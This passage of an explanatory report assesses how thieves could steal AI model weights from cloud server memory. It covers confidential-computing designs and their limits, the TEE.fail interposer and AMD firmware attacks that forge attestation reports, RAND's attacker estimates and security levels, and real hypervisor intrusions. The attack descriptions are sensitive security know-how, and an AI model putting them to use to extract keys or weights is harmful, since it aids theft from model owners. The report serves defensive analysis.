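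Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model. They warn owners to withdraw access from old guest images. Otherwise an attacker could start an image with a known flaw, pass attestation because the image is genuine, and then exploit the flaw to reach the weights.

### Do AWS's customers need this?

AWS distinguishes two aims. The first is to protect customers from the cloud operator, which AWS says its Nitro servers already do because its staff can't log in to them. This protection is always on, requires no changes to customers' software, and is written into AWS's service terms. AWS's current statement also covers data that customers send to a GPU. The second aim is to protect part of a customer's workload from the customer's own staff and software. For this, AWS offers Nitro Enclaves, which are sealed environments with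 no network connection or permanent storage. Even a root user in the customer's guest can't enter them.

Advocates of confidential computing want evidence that a system is running as designed, as well as a sound design. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, includes attestation in its definition of the term. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders may find it hard to verify a provider's limits on its own staff's access. For AWS, they cite a review by NCC Group that did not test the running system.

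AWS offers attestation through NitroTPM, which lets a customer prove which software a guest has started. But the evidence comes from a system that AWS designed and operates, so it gives little assurance to a customer who suspects AWS. With TDX or SEV-SNP, Intel or AMD signs the evidence, so a dishonest provider would have to defeat another company's hardware to forge it.

The customer then has to trust the chip makers, whose designs are hard to inspect too. Shen and Qin call AMD's security processor a proprietary black box, and Gu and colleagues studied NVIDIA's system partly to work out how it functions. Attestation also doesn't protect an owner if the key service releases keys without proper checks, whereas Nitro's restrictions apply even to customers who don't know about them. Attested hardware does offer some protection against the provider as a company, which Nitro's restrictions can't,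 but the provider still has physical control of the machine.

### What NVIDIA leaves out of its promise

Memory encryption doesn't protect against malicious guest images, flawed model servers or compromised key-release administrators. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes applications that write sensitive data to their logs. Attestation identifies the software in a guest but can't show that it is safe. The provider can still shut down the server or refuse to start the guest.

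The last two exclusions are side channels (such as timing) and physical attacks. NVIDIA's documents differ on physical attacks. The August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur excludes only "sophisticated" ones. It counts interposers on both PCIe and main memory among the basic attacks that the system should withstand. An interposer is a device inserted into a connection to record its traffic. Two months after the white paper, researchers published an attack that used an interposer on main memory.

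### TEE.fail and the forged report

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of that attack, describes building an interposer for DDR5, the current type of server memory, from second-hand parts for under $1,000. An earlier study had estimated the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of the host's kernel.

The interposer records only ciphertext, but server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. The researchers made the processor sign something, watched which ciphertexts it fetched from a table of known values, and worked out the secret key from the pattern. They extracted the attestation key of a fully updated Intel machine this way, and also recovered a signing key from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen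 5.

With the Intel key, they could sign reports falsely stating that any machine was genuine and protected. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran an AI program without protection.

If the owner's key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief could extract the attestation key from a machine at home, use it to forge a report and receive the decryption key without ever touching the server that runs the model. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and any credentials the key service requires.

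Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. Intel has indicated that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors. Two other 2025 attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, target the older DDR4 memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to deterministic encryption. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this from the server version to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

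A guarded data centre makes an interposer much harder to install. Some operators now check where a protected machine is, or release secrets only to specific processors they know are in a secure building. These checks would stop the thief with a machine at home, but they require some of the trust in the provider that attestation was supposed to replace. RAND's two highest security levels also call for protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD don't claim to provide in full.

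### An attack without physical access

Shen and Qin's attack needs no hardware tools, and in that respect is more worrying. It requires root on the host and the ability to replace the server's firmware. An administrator may have that ability through the management controller, and SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out hostile administrators. The researchers ran their own code on AMD's security processor and extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version, including fully updated ones.

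The researchers demonstrated the attack only on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They reported the first stage in January 2026 and the second in April. After the first report, AMD acknowledged that stage, asked them to keep it secret until 12 May, and issued a security brief. An owner can limit the danger by refusing to release keys to Milan processors.

Both attacks target a short key instead of the much larger weights. Both also go through the main processor, and NVIDIA's design depends on that processor being secure as well as the GPU. Dhar and colleagues avoided this dependence in a prototype built on a Huawei accelerator. The accelerator removes the host's access to its memory before decrypting the model, so the main processor never handles plaintext weights. The prototype slowed the models they tested by less than 1 percent, but it needed modified firmware, and they left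 side channels out of scope.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid compared the same eight-GPU B200 server with protection on and off. With protection on, well-configured language models produced about 1 to 3 percent less output. The GPUs did arithmetic just as fast. Most of the slowdown came from sending them instructions, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer, and from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

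| Workload on B200 GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, adapted software | About 3% |
| One GPU, unmodified software, model of 8 billion parameters | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The unmodified software performed badly because protection made the GPU wait after each piece of text while the result went back to the main processor. The performance loss was also larger for short answers. On eight GPUs, it was about 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens and a few percent at 2,048. Engineers also lose detailed performance measurements, which the GPU turns off because they could leak data.

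NVIDIA's tests, in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, found performance losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent on the newer B300, so the advertised "98% of performance" describes the better results. Nearly all these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models in protected environments. Their June 2026 search for earlier public measurements, described in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), found none for Blackwell and only one paper on several Hopper GPUs together.

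### Where owners can get it

In September 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*, only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offered protected H100 GPUs for production use, and no cloud yet offered this protection on Blackwell's B100. NVIDIA now lists it for the B200, B300 and RTX PRO 6000. According to NVIDIA's page *Confidential AI Solutions*, Apple plans to use the technology in its Private Cloud Compute service, and Dell and SpaceXAI use it to protect model weights on customers' own premises.

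The supported modes assign whole GPUs to one guest, so a small model that normally runs on a fraction of a GPU would need a GPU to itself. A protected guest can have up to eight GPUs. On Hopper, the eight-GPU mode leaves the NVLink traffic between them unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it. A model too large for eight GPUs has to span several servers. Asad and Grunseid expect protection to be harder in that case but did not measure it.

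## How likely is model theft by this route compared with others?

For most thieves, stealing a stored copy of a model is probably easier than reading it from memory. An attacker who tricks an engineer into revealing a password, or finds a forgotten copy of the checkpoint, can get the same weights without sharing a server with the victim or breaking through a hypervisor. Memory becomes a better target if the owner has encrypted the stored file and guards the key well, or if the thief already controls the host.

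*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares ways of stealing a model, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories, from password guessing to the military takeover of a data centre. It also estimates which attackers could use each one and describes five levels of security for stopping them.

### RAND's attackers and estimates

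RAND sorts attackers into five grades by the people, time and money they have. The lowest two are amateurs and professionals who look for easy targets. The third covers organised criminals and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. The fourth is a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency, with up to about 100 specialists working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million. The fifth is a state's top-priority operation, with up to about 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion.

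The experts helped RAND score each vector for each grade of attacker. The lowest score, 1, means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and the highest, 5, means more than 80 percent. The table gives these percentages for the vectors closest to the routes into a cloud server. RAND has no vector specifically for hypervisors or host administrators, so the examples in the first column show only where attacks through them seem to fit.

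| RAND's vector, with an example | Organised criminals or insiders | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking an engineer out of a password) | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Exposed credentials (a storage key left in public code) | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Less secure copies (a researcher's forgotten checkpoint) | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
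| Bribes and cooperation (a paid administrator) | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Third-party code (a malicious software package) | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about (a new VM escape) | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Flaws in AI software (NVIDIA's container toolkit) | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Vendors with access to information (the cloud provider) | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
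| Side channels (a leak through the processor's cache) | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

These figures are expert judgements from 2024, not measured success rates. RAND describes each one as a rough centre of the opinions it heard. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about side channels and what states can do.

The percentages measure whether an attacker could complete one useful step towards the weights at an average technology company with only basic security. The 60 to 80 percent figure for criminal groups is therefore not their chance of stealing a model with a VM escape. The vector for unknown flaws also covers every kind of software, including phones, browsers and office networks. Escapes from a well-maintained hypervisor are much rarer, and the attacker must also get a guest onto the right server. RAND puts the market price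 of an unknown flaw between $10,000 and $2.5 million.

Two factors, however, raise the likelihood of theft. AI models have made such flaws easier to find since RAND's interviews, as the discovery of PwnEscape in three days showed. Each score also covers only one operation against one target. If an attacker makes five independent attempts, each with a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly 67 to 92 percent.

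RAND's view of side channels matches the 2025 tests on cloud servers. Many experts thought that leaking a whole model this way was infeasible but that stealing a decryption key or login credential was realistic.

### The provider's staff and the provider itself

The low score for vendors doesn't cover all the risk from cloud providers, because an attacker who wants a provider's help can also use the vectors that involve people. RAND estimates that criminals have a 60 to 80 percent chance of finding someone to bribe or extort. RAND also points out that the person doesn't have to know whom they are working for, since a spy can pose as anyone and choose a story that suits the target's beliefs, for instance that the company ought to be more open.

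States can also place their own candidates in sensitive jobs. RAND considers this out of reach for criminals but gives a top-priority state operation a better than 80 percent chance of success. A large cloud provider hires far more people than an AI developer does, which gives a state more openings, though few of those jobs come with access to guests' memory.

Another vector, "organizationally approved access", covers cases where some or all of a company's leaders cooperate with the attacker. The estimate for a top-priority state operation is again over 80 percent. Limits on individual staff, such as AWS's, can't stop such cooperation. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its models if its own government were willing to use force or the law against it. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres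 across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

### Comparing the routes

RAND doesn't rate how much of a model an attacker could get through each vector or how likely the victim is to notice, so the following table gives judgements based on the demonstrated attacks and RAND's examples.

| Route | What the thief needs | Technical skill | What the thief gets | Chance of detection |
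|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory as a host administrator | Root on the host | Moderate | Every model on the server, after reconstruction | Low for the owner, higher for a provider that logs its staff's actions |
| Escaping from a neighbouring guest | A guest on the same server and a working flaw | High | The same | Low, unless the attack crashes the host |
| Copying the stored file | Permission to read it, and the key if the owner encrypted it | Low | The whole model, ready to run | High if someone watches the storage logs |
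| Stealing a credential | A careless engineer or an exposed key | Low to moderate | Whatever the credential opens | Moderate |
| Compromising a supplier | A way into the supplier's software | High | Possibly many companies' models | Low at first |
| Bribing the owner's staff | A willing person with access | Low | Whatever that person can reach | Moderate |

Stored data can leak without an attack. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token for Azure storage that gave wider permissions than they intended. That is about 270 times the size of Llama 3 70B. The data included backups of employees' computers with passwords and keys, which a thief could have used to reach other systems.

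Attackers often get credentials by deceiving people. In Uber's 2022 breach, the attacker tricked an employee and talked their way past the second login check. RAND also cites a Google Cloud report that attributes nearly half of the security incidents on its customers' accounts to weak passwords. Some of these accounts can presumably start and stop virtual machines or read storage, and an attacker who logs in to one doesn't need a VM escape.

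A thief who compromises a supplier can get code onto the machines that hold the weights. In December 2022, attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch with a malicious package that copied sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Attackers have also exploited flaws in Ray, a program that distributes AI work across many machines. RAND says the flaws let the attackers compromise models and read sensitive data, but the attackers also used the victims' hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

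Bribery needs the least technical skill, but it leaves a witness, and colleagues may become suspicious. A US Defense Department report cited by RAND found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. That figure excludes employees who were never caught.

The routes in the table can also be stages of one theft. A criminal might trick a provider's engineer out of a password, use it to get root on a host and then read the model from memory. RAND would count the first stage as social engineering and the second as expanding illegitimate access, and it gives criminals an over 80 percent chance of achieving the second. The last stage, reading memory, has no score of its own. What a stolen password would let thieves read therefore matters more to an owner than whether thieves prefer memory to passwords.

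A thief may not need the whole model. RAND warns that as little as 25 percent of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities if the model uses a "mixture of experts", a design in which different parts of the model handle different inputs. RAND cites no test of this, but if it is right, root access to one of four servers that share such a model could give a thief enough of the weights to be dangerous.

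### Attacks on hypervisors outside the laboratory

Criminals already attack hypervisors, mostly for ransom where their motive is known. On 4 March 2025, Broadcom disclosed three flaws in some of its VMware products, including ESXi, a hypervisor that many companies run in their own data centres. It said it had information that attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

One of the flaws let an administrator in a guest run code in the host process that serves that guest. Another let an attacker move from that process into the host's kernel, and the third leaked the process's memory. Together they allowed the kind of VM escape that researchers later demonstrated against KVM, but attackers found these flaws first. Broadcom did not say who the attackers were or what they wanted.

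In January 2026, the security company Huntress described an intrusion it had interrupted a month earlier. The attackers entered through a VPN, a remote connection to the victim's network, and carried a toolkit that probably exploited the same flaws. Huntress thought the attack could have ended in ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key.

Ransomware groups have also taken over ESXi hosts without an escape. In July 2024, Microsoft reported that several had exploited the way these hosts recognised administrators. An intruder with enough rights in the company's network could create a user group with a particular name, and the host would give its members full control. Hypervisors are attractive to these criminals because they can lock every guest on a host at once.

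These attacks show that criminals can gain enough control of a host to copy a model from its memory, at least in ordinary companies' data centres. They are weaker evidence about the large AI clouds, which mostly use other hypervisors and apply fixes faster.

### Has anyone stolen a model from memory?

None of RAND's real-world examples involves stealing weights from the memory of a host or a neighbouring guest. L1TF Reloaded, PwnEscape and GPUBreach aren't real-world thefts either, because researchers carried out those attacks on their own guests or machines, or with permission.

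The best-known leaks of AI models were simpler and began with copies that the developers had deliberately shared. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases are Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to selected researchers before it appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

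These cases became public because someone published the weights. A company or intelligence agency that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND also cites its 2017 study, which found that a flaw known only to the people exploiting it typically stays hidden from others for five years.

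The lack of reported cases is still some evidence that criminals rarely steal models from memory. If they did it often, some of them would probably have tried to sell or ransom a model by now. More likely, criminals have found easier ways to make money from a hypervisor, and most people who want a model's weights have found easier ways to get them. But the lack of reports is weak evidence about the best-equipped states, because they are the attackers most able to hide a theft.

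### Which security level protects a model in memory?

RAND defines five security levels, one for each of its five grades of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority state operations. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

At levels 1 and 2, an owner can keep the weights on a standard cloud service. Level 2 requires encryption for weights in storage and in transit over public networks, but not for weights in use. Its threat model also leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

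RAND's level 3 bars machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys from running less secure work, and specifically rules out the usual cloud practice of sharing machines between organisations. Like using any dedicated host, this protects against other tenants but not against the provider's administrators. For administrators, level 3 relies on vetting, requiring any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to match the owner's security. Level 4 adds confidential computing.

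RAND also wants owners to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. One proposal for level 3 lets approved researchers run any code beside the weights but caps the output at 400 KB an hour. Copying 140 GB at that rate would take 40 years. A variation allows each researcher 1 GB a month, with a suggested maximum of 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need almost 12 years to take 140 GB, but a thief who controlled all 50 accounts would need less than three months. RAND designed these limits for models of a terabyte or more and accepts that the approach may fail if much smaller models become dangerous.

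Limits in the owner's software wouldn't stop someone with root on the host. At RAND's level 4, hardware enforces the limit, for instance through low-bandwidth cables. The total output through all connections may not exceed a small share of the weights per year. RAND's example is 5 percent, which for Llama 3 70B is 7 GB a year. An administrator who had copied the model from memory would then have no fast connection to send it out. But the provider normally owns the cables, and RAND suspects that its storage rules for level 4 are not feasible with a standard cloud service. Some of the experts thought output limits in general were extremely useful and cheap, while others expected them to fail and to get in the way of legitimate work.

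RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, which calls for keeping weights in a completely isolated network or in specialised sealed hardware that didn't exist at the time.

### Standards since 2024

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) refers developers to RAND's levels for protecting the most advanced models. It recommends the US government's Cybersecurity Framework or comparable standards as a general minimum for unreleased weights. A later RAND report applies the same method to algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines a separate set of five levels. These ideas are harder to protect than weights because more people and systems hold them.

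The most ambitious project tries to turn level 5 into a working standard. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in March, has 43 controls that extend a catalogue of security measures US government agencies already use. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies must plan these years ahead if they want to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It also proposes a physical limit on the bandwidth out of the area that holds the weights, so that a thief can't send them out even if other defences fail.

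The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists more than 50 participants in the work on this standard, including AI companies, chip makers and data centre operators, but taking part doesn't commit them to follow it. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wants the United States to treat the goal as a national project, as he writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo also expects AI models to give weaker attackers more of the abilities that only states have had. RAND's grades would then still be useful for describing what an attack requires, but more groups would belong in the upper grades.

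### What developers have promised

AI developers' safety policies usually say which attackers a model's security should stop. RAND observed in 2024 that these policies did not yet set out concrete security measures. Two policies from 2025 went further, though companies often revise such policies.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter security standard, ASL-3, to a new model. The standard covered attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not by sophisticated insiders or states that target Anthropic specifically. The policy required Anthropic to document how models on a partner's servers would meet the same criteria. A dishonest administrator at a cloud provider could count as either a corporate spy or a sophisticated insider, so it is unclear whether the standard covered one. Anthropic also said it had begun to limit the bandwidth out of the systems that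 hold its weights, the kind of measure that RAND's experts had argued about.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended RAND's level 2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. A developer could therefore follow the level 2 recommendation while running a model on a server shared with other customers, where anyone with root on the host could read its weights.
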